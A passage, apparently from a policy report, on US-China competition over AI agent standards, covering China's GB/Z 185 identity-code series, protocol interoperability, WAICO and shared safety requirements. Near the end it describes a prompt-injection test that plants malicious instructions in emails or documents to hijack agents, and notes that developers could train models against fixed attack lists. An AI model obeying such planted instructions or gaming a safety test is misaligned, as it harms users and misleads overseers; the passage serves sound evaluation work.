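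OpenSandbox was already public before the draft appeared, so AAIF can go on using the existing code. But if Alibaba now develops a better way to isolate agents, and that falls under one of the 23 technologies, the method would not yet be public when Alibaba decided to post it to OpenSandbox. The promise of simplified licences for open-source exports suggests that a first release could still need approval.

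Contributions to SC 42 raise a similar question, because working drafts go to experts from dozens of countries before they are public. Most comments on a draft contain no restricted technology, but a detailed test method based on an unreleased model might. The US rule exempts such a contribution if the participants intend to publish the standard, but AsiaOne's account of the Chinese draft mentions no equivalent exemption for standards work.

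The effect will depend on how narrowly the ministry describes the technologies and how quickly it handles applications. A wait of a few weeks would matter little in a three-year ISO project, but it could easily make a proposal miss the next version of MCP. Large companies have lawyers who can deal with this, but a start-up might submit a more general proposal that leaves out its best material.

Chinese officials may also want tighter limits than the draft contains. Reuters reported in July that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would make it harder for a standards group to test its work on those models, even if their developers were willing to help.

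Private security findings would again be the hardest case. If an engineer at Alibaba discovered how to hijack agents built on Claude, the details might have to be registered in Beijing before the engineer could send them to Anthropic. If the engineer worked at Huawei, Anthropic might also need a US licence to reply.

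## Are China's own agent standards compatible with those used elsewhere?

Export rules limit what Chinese and American engineers can tell each other, but each country can still publish its own standards. On June 26, 2026, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) presented seven documents on how AI agents should connect, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. Software could probably translate messages between agents that follow these documents into the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). The identity system is harder to reconcile, because a registration provider has to vouch for each agent before that agent can deal with others.

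### The seven documents

MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), an explanation from China's industry ministry, gives the subject of each part:

1. General architecture, which divides the system into five "domains": users, agents, identity services, connection services, and tools and other resources.
2. Identity codes: their format, assignment and management.
3. Identity management: registration, accounts, credentials and authentication.
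4. Agent descriptions: how a provider registers, publishes and updates a statement of what its agent can do.
5. Discovery: how one agent finds another.
6. Interaction between agents, in pairs, in groups or in a mixture of the two.
7. Tool invocation: how an agent calls outside tools, and in what data format.

Together they define a domestic protocol called the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP), according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. Most of the subjects they cover overlap with MCP or A2A. The ministry mentions both protocols but argues that they have produced no consensus and "fail to fully meet the needs of industry development". It doesn't say which needs are unmet. The main one is probably agent identity, since SESEC reports that there is no international agreement on it and that China is moving to fill the gap.

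CESI, the ministry's standards institute, led the drafting. The ministry says more than 70 companies took part, but 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* ("Eight national standards in the 'AI: Agent Interconnection' series officially released"), reports over 30 organisations and eight standards. The named drafters are Huawei, Tsinghua University and a software company from the Inspur group. Huawei is the only one of the 11 leading model developers named in these accounts, though others may be among the 70 or more companies the ministry counts.

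China developed its agent standards quickly. CESI and more than 80 organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at the 2025 World AI Conference, and pilot users were testing the protocol by December. A catalogue entry for the identity code, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), is dated May 22. A 36-month ISO project begun at the same time as the initiative would still have two years left.

The "Z" in GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, which companies don't have to follow. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* warns against ignoring these documents, because they increasingly lead to formal national standards and may later become conditions for selling in China. SAC says that for new technologies it issues guidance first and strengthens it later. It plans to make the identity code mandatory once pilot users have tested it and reported back, but it hasn't announced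 a date. Standards on auditing agents and on trade between them are also coming, and SESEC could not tell whether those would be mandatory.

### How an agent gets and uses an identity code

Suppose a shoe shop in Hangzhou runs a sales agent and wants it to follow the series. The ministry's explanation implies roughly this sequence:

1. The shop applies to an identity registration service provider, which verifies the agent.
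2. The provider opens an account, assigns a code that belongs to this agent alone, and issues credentials.
3. The shop registers a description of what the agent can do.
4. A customer's agent looks for a shoe seller through a discovery service, which searches the descriptions.
5. Before any other exchange, the two agents check each other's credentials. The result also determines what each may access.
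6. If something changes or goes wrong, the provider can update, suspend, restore or revoke the identity.

The ministry describes the code as hierarchical but doesn't list its fields. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a proposal to the IETF from a Beijing telecoms university, gives a good idea of them. It suggests that an "agent identity code" may contain the registration centre, the agent's provider, serial numbers for the agent and for the running copy, and a check code. The draft dates from January, five months before SAC's announcement, and four of its five domains have the same names as those in the GB/Z series. The two texts probably share an origin, though the ministry doesn't mention the draft.

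The ministry also does not name the registration providers. According to a translation on the news site Coinlive, China's May 2026 guidelines on agents call for exploring a registration platform that would handle digital identity and search, and let people look up an agent's developer, protocols and compliance certificates. Codes are already in use on a small scale. Huanqiu reported in July that a ceremony in Beijing marked the issue of the first codes, about 2,000 of them, to agents in priority industries.

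### The other national identity system

State bodies have also built a separate identity system for agents. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for organisations that helped build it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear how the system will relate to the GB/Z codes.

The system tries to make an agent's owner traceable without telling shops who the owner is. The owner first proves their identity, including through a face check, to a service of the police ministry. That service sends a reference number instead of a name to the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency. The centre links the number to the agent's cryptographic key and issues a credential. A shop that checks the credential learns only that the agent's owner is a verified person or company. To identify the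 owner, a legal authority has to compel the centre to disclose the reference number and then compel the police ministry to match it to a name.

He and colleagues acknowledge that this protects owners from companies far better than from the state. The system has no technical safeguard against an authority that can compel both agencies. Government agencies can also ask the centre to block an owner's agents, and the rules on appeals are not yet settled. Using the system is voluntary for now, but a shop may refuse agents without the credential.

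### How the protocols compare

A Chinese protocol does not have to depend on a state registry. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, lets website owners publish lists of their agents. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) explains that search services can then crawl and index the agents' descriptions. No single organisation has to approve an agent before others can find it.

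| | GB/Z 185 (AIP) | MCP | A2A | Agent Network Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique code and credentials from a registration provider | OAuth tokens for access; no universal agent code | An agent card, which the operator can sign | An identifier tied to a web domain |
| Discovery | A service that searches registered descriptions | The client needs the server's address | A card at a fixed web address | Lists on web domains, plus search services |
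| Messages | Pairs, groups or a mixture | Requests from a client to a server | Tasks that one agent hands to another | Agents can negotiate a format |
| Tool use | Part 7 of the series | The protocol's main purpose | Left to other protocols such as MCP | Through interfaces in the agent's description |
| Who runs the registry | Identity registration service providers | The protocol requires none | No standard registry | No single operator |

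The last row matters most. Under GB/Z 185, an agent's standing comes from its registration, whereas A2A lets a shop publish its own card and leaves others to decide whether to believe it. A fraudster can therefore publish an A2A card in minutes, though requiring registration allows a registrar to turn away an honest shop.

### What a software bridge could do

A bridge is software that translates between two protocols. An AIP message could express nearly everything in an A2A request for one pair in size 43, so a bridge could rewrite the request and pass the answer back. Tool calls should be about as easy, since a call under either MCP or Part 7 needs to name a tool and supply its inputs. Group conversations would take more work, because the bridge would have to break them into A2A tasks between pairs of agents.

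Chinese designs already mix the protocols. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes engineers from China Telecom and the software company AsiaInfo, proposes gateways that assign identity codes, while the agents talk to each other through A2A and can reach tools through MCP. The State Information Center's identity system also connects to agents through an MCP server. *Co-TAP* (2025) describes a registry that stores A2A agents and MCP servers in a common format, with extra fields for details specific to each protocol. Huawei helped draft GB/Z 185 and uses A2A in its phones, so at least one company has a direct interest in making the two work together.

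A2A can accommodate an extra identity requirement. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) adapts it for licensing nuclear reactors. Each agent's card must declare a special profile, and all participants use one vocabulary for permissions. A Chinese profile could similarly require a card to include an identity code. In the nuclear design, though, each organisation decides for itself which permissions each agent gets.

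A bridge is not enough for that decision. It can copy a code from one message format to another, but someone in authority has to accept a French company's certificate as equivalent to a Chinese registrar's assurance.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) offers a way to link agent registries, which its designers tested on Alibaba Cloud's Qwen agent platform. An agent registers its key and description, and a "resolver" then gathers records from several registries so that agents elsewhere can find it. The resolver takes records only from registries it trusts. The arrangement could work well if a Chinese resolver trusted a French registry and a French resolver trusted a Chinese one, but code can't settle which registries each resolver should trust. According to He and colleagues, no agreements on mutual recognition of agent identities exist yet.

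### The shoe purchase in both systems

Suppose the shop in Oregon has sold out, and the only remaining pair of last year's running shoes is at a shop in Hangzhou. If that shop uses A2A, the purchase starts as it would in Oregon. The sale could still fail over payment or delivery, but A2A itself doesn't require the Lyon firm to register with anyone in China.

Now suppose the shop accepts only agents that follow GB/Z 185. The Lyon agent may not find the shop at all, because Liu and colleagues make searching across separate registration areas optional, and the final series may well do the same. If the customer supplies the shop's address, the agent still fails the credential check because it has no code, even though a bridge could have translated every message after that point.

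The Lyon firm would then have three possible ways forward:

- It could register in China, if a provider accepts foreign companies. The ministry's explanation doesn't address this. The firm would also give a Chinese provider the power to suspend its agent.
- A Chinese provider could recognise a European credential. This would be the cleanest solution, but it needs an agreement between institutions that currently have none.
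- A registered company in China could buy the shoes on the agent's behalf. The Hangzhou shop would see the intermediary's code and might never learn which foreign agent placed the order. A strict rule of one code per agent could make this awkward for an intermediary with thousands of foreign customers.

The same problem arises when trade runs in the other direction. A Chinese shopping agent with a valid code could read the Oregon shop's card, and the shop might be willing to serve it. But the GB/Z series requires both agents to prove their identities before they interact, so a Chinese agent that follows the rule strictly must refuse to deal with a shop whose agent has no recognised credential.

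For now, most such sales can avoid the obstacle because the series is guidance. The Hangzhou shop could support A2A for foreign customers and AIP for domestic ones. A mandatory code might remove that choice. SESEC expects it to apply to all agents operating in China, but it isn't clear whether that includes an agent that runs in Lyon and visits a shop in Hangzhou.

### Security guidance and the November convention

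The identity code is part of a wider Chinese effort to control what agents do. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official says the May guidelines respond to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and agents getting out of control. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines are the first in which China systematically treats agents as future infrastructure, separate from the language models inside them.

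The guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions the agent may make alone. The user should know about the agent's own decisions and keep the final say. The shopping agent would therefore have to establish whether its 100-euro limit includes shipping. This approach is more demanding than MCP's recommendation that a human be able to refuse a tool call, although the guidelines leave the details to later rules.

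The guidelines also call for "behaviour fencing" to keep an agent within the law, security checks on the models and tools it relies on, and a system for sharing warnings about weaknesses. In sensitive fields, regulators can require registration, testing and the recall of faulty products. Oversight of low-risk uses such as office work and entertainment would rely mostly on companies' own tests and reports. The guidelines support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. According to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, they also call for wider promotion and use of standards such as AIP and encourage companies to build products that follow the relevant standards.

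On November 4, industry responded to the guidelines' call for self-regulation when CAICT and 19 other organisations issued a self-discipline convention for agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. A federation of internet associations organised the drafting. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) ("20 leading Chinese organisations join forces") names Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Baidu, Ant Group and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, among the founders. The phone makers Honor and OPPO and several security companies also joined.

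ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures as trust systems, connecting infrastructure, interoperability, security, governance, user protection, industrial use and wider access. On security, the founders promise to assess risks in advance, monitor running agents and cut off abnormal behaviour. They also promise to check the sources of models and plug-ins, share information about risks and handle risks jointly, according to 崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* ("Agents now have a self-discipline convention on secure interconnection").

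These promises would help the Lyon firm's customers if the founders kept them abroad as well as at home. The convention relies on supervision by industry bodies and the public, which is a weak way to enforce anything outsiders can't see. A Tencent vice-president told 崔 that the company already records its agents' data access and tool calls, and automatically blocks high-risk operations, but comparing its practice with any other company's would require a common test.

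ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi all signed the Chinese convention but don't appear in AAIF's announced membership rounds. Meituan and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are not among the reported founders of either the convention or AAIF. Press reports name 19 of the convention's 20 founders, so at most one of these five companies could have signed without being named. Their absence from foreign standards groups may therefore have as much to do with their own priorities, or the size of their staff, as with any barrier abroad.

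The convention also commits its founders to develop technology for "protocol compatibility and mutual recognition" and to take part in international standards work, according to 第一财经's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026). The convention doesn't require them to recognise foreign credentials. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told 崔 that even within China, connecting agents across companies and platforms was still at the technical validation stage.

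### Fragmentation, or a first draft?

Foreign developers have reason to see the series as a step towards a divided market. They already have MCP and A2A, and China has added another protocol that does much the same jobs and intends to make part of it compulsory. He and colleagues predict a split for a deeper reason. In their view, a country whose courts effectively restrain the state should refuse to trace an agent's owner for a country whose courts don't, unless the request satisfies the first country's legal process. Agent identities would then be much less useful across borders, even if every computer could read them.

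International standards often start as national ones. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, grew out of a British standard. MCP and A2A each began inside a single American company, and European bodies are drafting their own AI standards without waiting for ISO. China also published an English translation of the GB/Z series at the World AI Conference in July, so foreign developers have at least some access to the text.

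This reply is convincing for guidance that others can read, criticise and borrow from, but much less so for a compulsory code. A foreign company could ignore the British security standard and still do business in Britain, while an agent without a required code might have no lawful way to serve Chinese customers.

How much damage a mandatory Chinese rule does could depend on whether it comes before or after an international standard. If ISO or ITU finishes a relevant identity standard first, WTO rules could oblige China to base its product regulation on it. If the Chinese rule comes first, no international standard will constrain it, and foreign companies that have already paid to comply might prefer an international standard that resembles the Chinese one.

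SESEC considers it highly likely that China will test its agent protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, IEC and ITU, but it names no such proposal so far. Related ideas have already reached the IETF. Besides the two proposals for identity codes, they include a design from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, put forward in May (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway*), and another that engineers from Tsinghua and a Beijing laboratory presented in March (Chao, Cui and Du, 2026, *AI Agent Discovery and Invocation Protocol*, slides). Anyone can submit such drafts, so they show Chinese interest in an international standard but not that the Chinese designs have international support.

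SESEC reports that an industry ministry official urged participants at a June meeting on the series to align with international standards and to promote Chinese standards abroad. Those aims are compatible if other countries help revise the Chinese text, but not if China promotes it as finished. Huanqiu reports plans for Russian and Arabic versions and for promotion in Southeast Asia. If only some countries there adopted the codes, the Lyon firm could need a Chinese-style registration to buy shoes in Jakarta but only an A2A card to buy them in Singapore.

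## Why do governments distrust each other's role in standards?

American critics think the Chinese state uses its companies to shape international standards for political and commercial ends. Chinese officials think American talk of open, industry-led standards is a way to keep the United States ahead. Each side can cite the other's documents as support. But there is little evidence that China has successfully manipulated standards bodies, and the American companies that work in those bodies seem less alarmed than many analysts.

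The American case for distrusting China's role depends on three claims: the Chinese state directs what its companies do in standards bodies, standards can carry political preferences, and early standards bring market power. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a government can direct its companies without any committee adopting what they propose.

### Does the state direct Chinese companies?

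The Chinese government largely directs standards work at home. In *A 'China Model?'*, Wilson (2020) called China's standards system more government-directed and less open to foreigners than the American and European systems. Wilson was testifying to a US congressional commission on behalf of an American technology industry group. CESI, the institute that runs China's mirror committee for SC 42, also certifies products against the standards it helps to write.

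The best-known incident abroad dates from 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, a 2023 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Feldgoise call this a blatant violation of standards bodies' rules. Wilson describes a milder form of coordination at 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network specifications, where a Chinese standards association held its own meetings to agree on positions. Some Chinese participants also split one contribution into many to earn more government rewards.

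To find out how common manipulation was, Sheehan and Feldgoise read what 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, had told NIST about Chinese participation. One described an instance of undue influence, and two more said the concern existed. American standards professionals also told the two researchers privately that Chinese participants usually follow the rules. The sample is small, and Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington.

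Wilson likewise found that Chinese participation had caused procedural problems but no undue influence. The industry group's members presumably had business in China to protect, which may have softened the testimony, but they would also have been among the first to lose from rigged standards. At 3GPP, stricter enforcement of the rules on who may vote had already reduced the problems. Some working groups also limited each company to one contribution per agenda item.

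The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security institute, says in *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) that Chinese entities "often dominate" international technical bodies. It gives no figures, and counts of committee posts in ISO and IEC don't support the claim.

State direction also doesn't guarantee a coherent plan. A Chinese research project called "China Standards 2035", which worried many people in Washington, recommended a stronger role for industry within a state-guided system. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, the recommendations set off intense infighting in the Chinese bureaucracy, which never fully adopted them.

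The concern is most justified at ITU. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that bloc voting tends to occur in bodies where governments are the members, and participants often complain that geopolitics drives ITU's telecoms standards. Most of the formal work on agents also takes place at ITU. Bloc voting would achieve little at AAIF, where American companies hold most of the deciding seats.

### Can a standard carry political preferences?

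The usual example is facial recognition. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Critics worried partly because developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, and some were already buying Chinese surveillance equipment. A specification that looks purely technical, such as a list of the facial features that a database should record, also helps determine whom the police can search for.

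The episode shows that Chinese companies tried to standardise surveillance technology. It is weaker evidence of a political plan, since companies that sell cameras have an obvious commercial reason to want a standard for them. But China Telecom is state-owned, so the commercial and political motives are hard to separate.

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) extends the argument to AI, claiming that China has so far treated the safety of AI models mainly as a matter of regime security. It cites a safety benchmark from CAICT, a government think tank, whose "content safety" category covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. Under such a test, a model's answer about Taiwan could presumably count as a safety failure.

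That benchmark is a domestic test, and Wong and Fedasiuk's argument would be stronger with an example of China proposing something similar abroad. Such a proposal is plausible, since CAICT is one of the four supporters of ITU's planned document on evaluating the security of agents. Nothing known about that document suggests political content, but delegates from other countries have good reason to read its list of tests carefully.

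Sheehan and Feldgoise answer that a bad standard has to be approved and then used before it has an effect. The main standards bodies look for consensus, so one country can't easily force a text on everyone else. A divided committee can also publish several options and leave the choice to the market, as ISO's committee on shipping containers did. Once a standard is approved, using it is usually voluntary, and companies already ignore many of ITU's standards.

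But Sheehan and Feldgoise also describe a way around the second stage. WTO rules push governments to base product regulations on international standards, and China can exploit this by getting ITU to approve a domestic standard and then requiring it at home as an international one. Suppose ITU approved an identity code for agents very similar to the one in GB/Z 185. Beijing could make the code compulsory and tell foreign companies that it was only following an international standard.

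### Do early standards bring market power?

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that a country that sets standards keeps its technological lead and gives its companies an advantage abroad. If other countries adopt Chinese rules, Chinese developers can export their models more easily, while American developers face extra costs and political dilemmas. They also fear that cheap open-weight Chinese models will entrench Chinese standards wherever people use those models.

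Sheehan and Feldgoise partly agree. A company whose patented technology becomes a global standard gets a head start and can collect royalties from everyone who uses it. Royalties have mattered a lot in mobile telecoms but are probably a minor issue for protocols such as MCP and A2A, which anyone can implement. The head start matters more, and so far American companies have it.

The link between models and standards is also looser than Wong and Fedasiuk imply. The Lyon firm can run Qwen with MCP without using China's Agent Interconnection Protocol. FDD reports that Alibaba explicitly designs its latest products to work with agents made in the West, which is the opposite of locking customers in. Still, models may influence what people regard as normal behaviour. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026),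 thinks Chinese norms might spread more through infrastructure and models than through official documents.

China has had little success imposing standards through the size of its market. Wilson describes two attempts, a Wi-Fi security standard called WAPI and a 3G mobile standard called TD-SCDMA. Both were incompatible with the technology used elsewhere, and China's insistence on TD-SCDMA delayed its own move to 4G. China then took part in developing the international standard for 5G.

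Analysts have also warned that China uses the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, to tie countries to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases beyond a handful of railways, either because the problem is small or because few people have written about it. China has signed many agreements with partner countries on recognising each other's standards, but Chinese standards experts say these have "no substance".

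### What American companies complain about

Wilson was much harsher about standards made inside China. The complaints from 2020 included these:

- Foreign companies couldn't take a full part in some important technical committees, including in decisions.
- Committees drafted and approved standards so quickly that there was often no time for real discussion.
- The government often treated "recommended" standards as compulsory.
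- China adopted international standards with substantial changes, such as requiring Chinese encryption, so foreign companies had to redesign their products.

A 2019 law was supposed to open the committees to foreign companies, but Wilson testified too early to know whether it had worked. The complaint about recommended standards gives foreign agent developers good reason to want to join the process behind GB/Z 185.

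Even so, Wilson defended working with Chinese companies internationally. Western experts had spent years urging China to join international bodies instead of writing its own standards at home, and it had largely done so. Wilson advised Washington to fund government experts to attend meetings consistently and to help foreign participants get visas in time. Visa delays had kept some standards' main drafters away from meetings in the United States.

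Sheehan and Feldgoise report that American and European standards experts think summarily excluding China would probably destroy the international system. Wong and Fedasiuk are far more suspicious of Beijing, but they also want the United States to join multilateral work on AI rules instead of leaving it to China. FDD wants NIST to help the United States compete. None of these critics argues for keeping Chinese engineers out of standards meetings.

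### How the American programme looks from Beijing

Chinese distrust needs little detective work, because the US government states its aims openly. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST announced on February 17, 2026 with the declared aim of American dominance, has three lines of work:

1. Helping industry develop agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies.
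2. Supporting open-source protocols that a community develops and maintains.
3. Research on the security and identity of agents.

The announcement also promises that the benefits will spread "across the world", and it does not mention China. FDD welcomed the initiative and presented it as a response to China's growth. A Moonshot engineer who sent NIST a useful comment would be helping a programme whose stated purpose is to keep companies like Moonshot behind.

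The initiative has produced more consultation than standards so far. There were requests for comment on agent security and identity, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that CAISI, the NIST centre in charge, also planned listening sessions with people from finance, health care and education. As of November, the laboratory demonstration of agent identity was still only planned. Despite its ambitious language, the programme has little direct control over agent protocols.

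Chinese officials make a wider argument about who benefits from AI. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Premier Li Qiang warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where many of the delegates were from developing countries. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a later analysis in which a Chinese open-source institute argues that China offers an open, multilateral path that helps poorer countries develop, while the United States relies on export controls and exclusive groups of allies.

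The complaint about restrictions has some merit. A Chinese company that helps build a shared system for vouching for agents needs to know it can keep using that system. After the US government's order against DeepSeek, an American promise that a registry or certification scheme will stay neutral is harder to believe, even if it comes from a private consortium.

China's claim to represent the open alternative is less convincing. Its 2021 outline for national standards describes standards as a tool for upgrading industry, and Wilson's account of its domestic committees is hard to reconcile with openness. Stated national ambition is also a poor basis for judging a technical text. American leadership may have been one of NIST's aims, but an engineer in Hangzhou can check every line of MCP for a hidden disadvantage. Nobody can check in advance how a registrar or a certification board will behave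 in a crisis.

### The UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China wants much of this discussion to take place between governments. In 2023 it proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, in 2024 a plan to help developing countries build AI skills and capacity, and in 2025 a Global AI Governance Action Plan. All three give the UN a prominent role. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, whom CEIAS also consulted, says China prefers the parts of UN digital policy that governments control to those that give companies and civil society a larger role.

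Multilateral and industry-led standard-setting are both respectable principles, but each government favours venues that suit it. A multilateral process, in which each country has a vote, helps China because it has many diplomatic partners, while an industry-led process helps the United States because it has most of the companies that started the leading agent protocols.

In July 2025 China also proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). That November, President Xi Jinping said WAICO should support cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, according to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, WAICO is outside the UN system,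 as Caixin Global (2026) points out.

WAICO had 38 founding members by November 9, when Xinhua reported that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, so it seems to have needed two more at that point. WAICO may still not formally exist.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of the members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Vietnam. Besides Russia, the European countries listed are Belarus, Georgia and Serbia. The list doesn't include the United States, Japan, India or any EU country.

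WAICO's official functions include aligning technical standards and promoting interoperability. Its Council is to decide by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend a meeting. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. China has one vote, like every other member, but if only three countries ratified, China would need just one partner to pass a decision.

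WAICO is unlikely to write a rival to MCP. Its agreement sets up a Council and a Secretariat and allows for working groups, and it has announced no agent standard so far. Blablová sees it mostly as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, such as training courses. Caster takes it more seriously because a body that trains officials and brings governments together can gradually change what those governments accept as good practice and may then promote elsewhere.

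Caster's mechanism probably deserves the most attention in the case of agents. If Chinese-run courses taught officials in Indonesia, a WAICO member, how to regulate agents, those officials might see a Chinese-style identity code as the obvious choice. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead members to adopt Chinese-led standards.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

The two presidents set out their positions on November 19, 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Donald Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Reports differ on what he then rejected. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation", whereas Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı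 çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Robust regulation would include strict American laws, while "globalist" regulation refers to international rules.

Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July, he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. According to the ministry, Trump also wanted to cooperate on "super intelligence", but its account describes no specific safety mechanism that the two leaders agreed on.

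Trump's rejection doesn't rule out shared standards, since companies usually adopt them by choice and NIST's initiative seeks American leadership in the bodies that write them. A US delegate to SC 42 could oppose every international AI law and still vote for a common log format. Requirements that governments elsewhere might turn into law are more difficult. For example, a standard for when an agent must ask its user's permission could become the basis of a regulation in Brazil or Indonesia, and an American official who took the president's words literally might try to weaken it for that reason.

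Xi's position is hard to test because China has offered coordination in general terms. A sceptical American would want to know whether China would let foreign experts examine its models, and whether it would change GB/Z 185 at their request. Neither president answered such detailed questions in his speech.

### The EU and developing countries

The EU has its own AI rules and can write standards for them without Chinese or American permission. Magliveras thinks it will never be interested in joining WAICO, partly because the AI Act already gives it a compulsory system. Wilson notes that participation in the EU's standards process tends to favour EU-based organisations, particularly when companies will use the standard to show that they comply with European law. Chinese and American developers therefore face some of the same difficulty in taking part.

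Caster urges Europeans to treat WAICO as a competitor to their own approach based on individual rights, and cites Serbia's membership as a warning. This is one campaigner's view, not EU policy. But an identity system that lets a state trace every agent's owner would be hard to reconcile with a rights-based approach, whichever country proposed it.

Many developing countries refuse to choose between Washington and Beijing. Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) analysed 327 official policy documents from the African Union, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. It found that these regions were combining approaches, which it calls "pragmatic pluralism". But the United States and China belong to both the G20 and APEC, so not all of the documents represent the views of developing countries alone. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a Fudan University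 report, Guan warns against treating those countries as a single bloc or as passive recipients of rules made by others.

Kazakhstan shows why a government might join both camps. In June it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative on AI and supply chains, and three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. By October it was the only country in both, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Its two national supercomputers run on American Nvidia chips, and one was delayed by the wait for a US export licence. Its main Kazakh-language models build on Meta's. China supplies other parts of its AI systems.

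A country in that position would lose more than either superpower if agents used two incompatible identity systems, because its shops and banks would have to support both. It has a strong interest in a common standard but few engineers to send to meetings. At the opening of the Shanghai conference in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI.

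## Can safety requirements be shared when testing and disclosure differ?

A Kazakh bank could accept payment requests from American and Chinese agents in a single message format, but it would find it much harder to tell whether both agents were safe enough to deal with. Developers in the two countries publish different amounts of evidence, and their governments test for partly different things. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so others can modify them after testing, and the version that reaches the bank may be untested. A shared requirement still looks feasible for some dangers, especially the danger that an agent will obey a stranger's hidden instructions.

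### What a safety requirement needs

Suppose a standard prohibited shopping agents from following instructions hidden in product reviews. Every company could sign it, but little would change until the standard also included a test and a passing threshold, such as at most one successful attack in 1,000 attempts. The standard would also need to require evidence that outsiders can check, by repeating the test or inspecting the records, and make someone responsible for repairing or withdrawing an agent that fails.

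CAISI, a centre at NIST, already has a test of this kind. The test gives an agent a task in a simulated office and plants a malicious instruction in an email, a calendar event or a document. If the agent carries out the instruction, the attacker has hijacked it.

The pass mark is harder to agree on than the test. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks written for the new version succeeded far more often than the old ones. A pass mark therefore means little unless the standard also fixes how many attempts the tester gets and whether the tester may tailor attacks to the model. A fixed public list of attacks would be easier to agree on, but developers could train their models against it.

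Scores can also differ between tests of the same model. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in building a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it in an assessment that CAISI finished on July 8, 2026, and 24% in a joint British and American assessment about two weeks later. If a standard required extra safeguards for scores above 23%, only the second result would have triggered them.

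### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is probably the fullest public comparison of agents. Of 95 candidates, it includes the 30 that met its criteria at the end of 2025. Each agent had to work with little supervision, plan several steps ahead, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be a general-purpose product that people could use without programming. In addition, either the agent had to attract a lot of public interest, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to one of several groups of leading AI companies.

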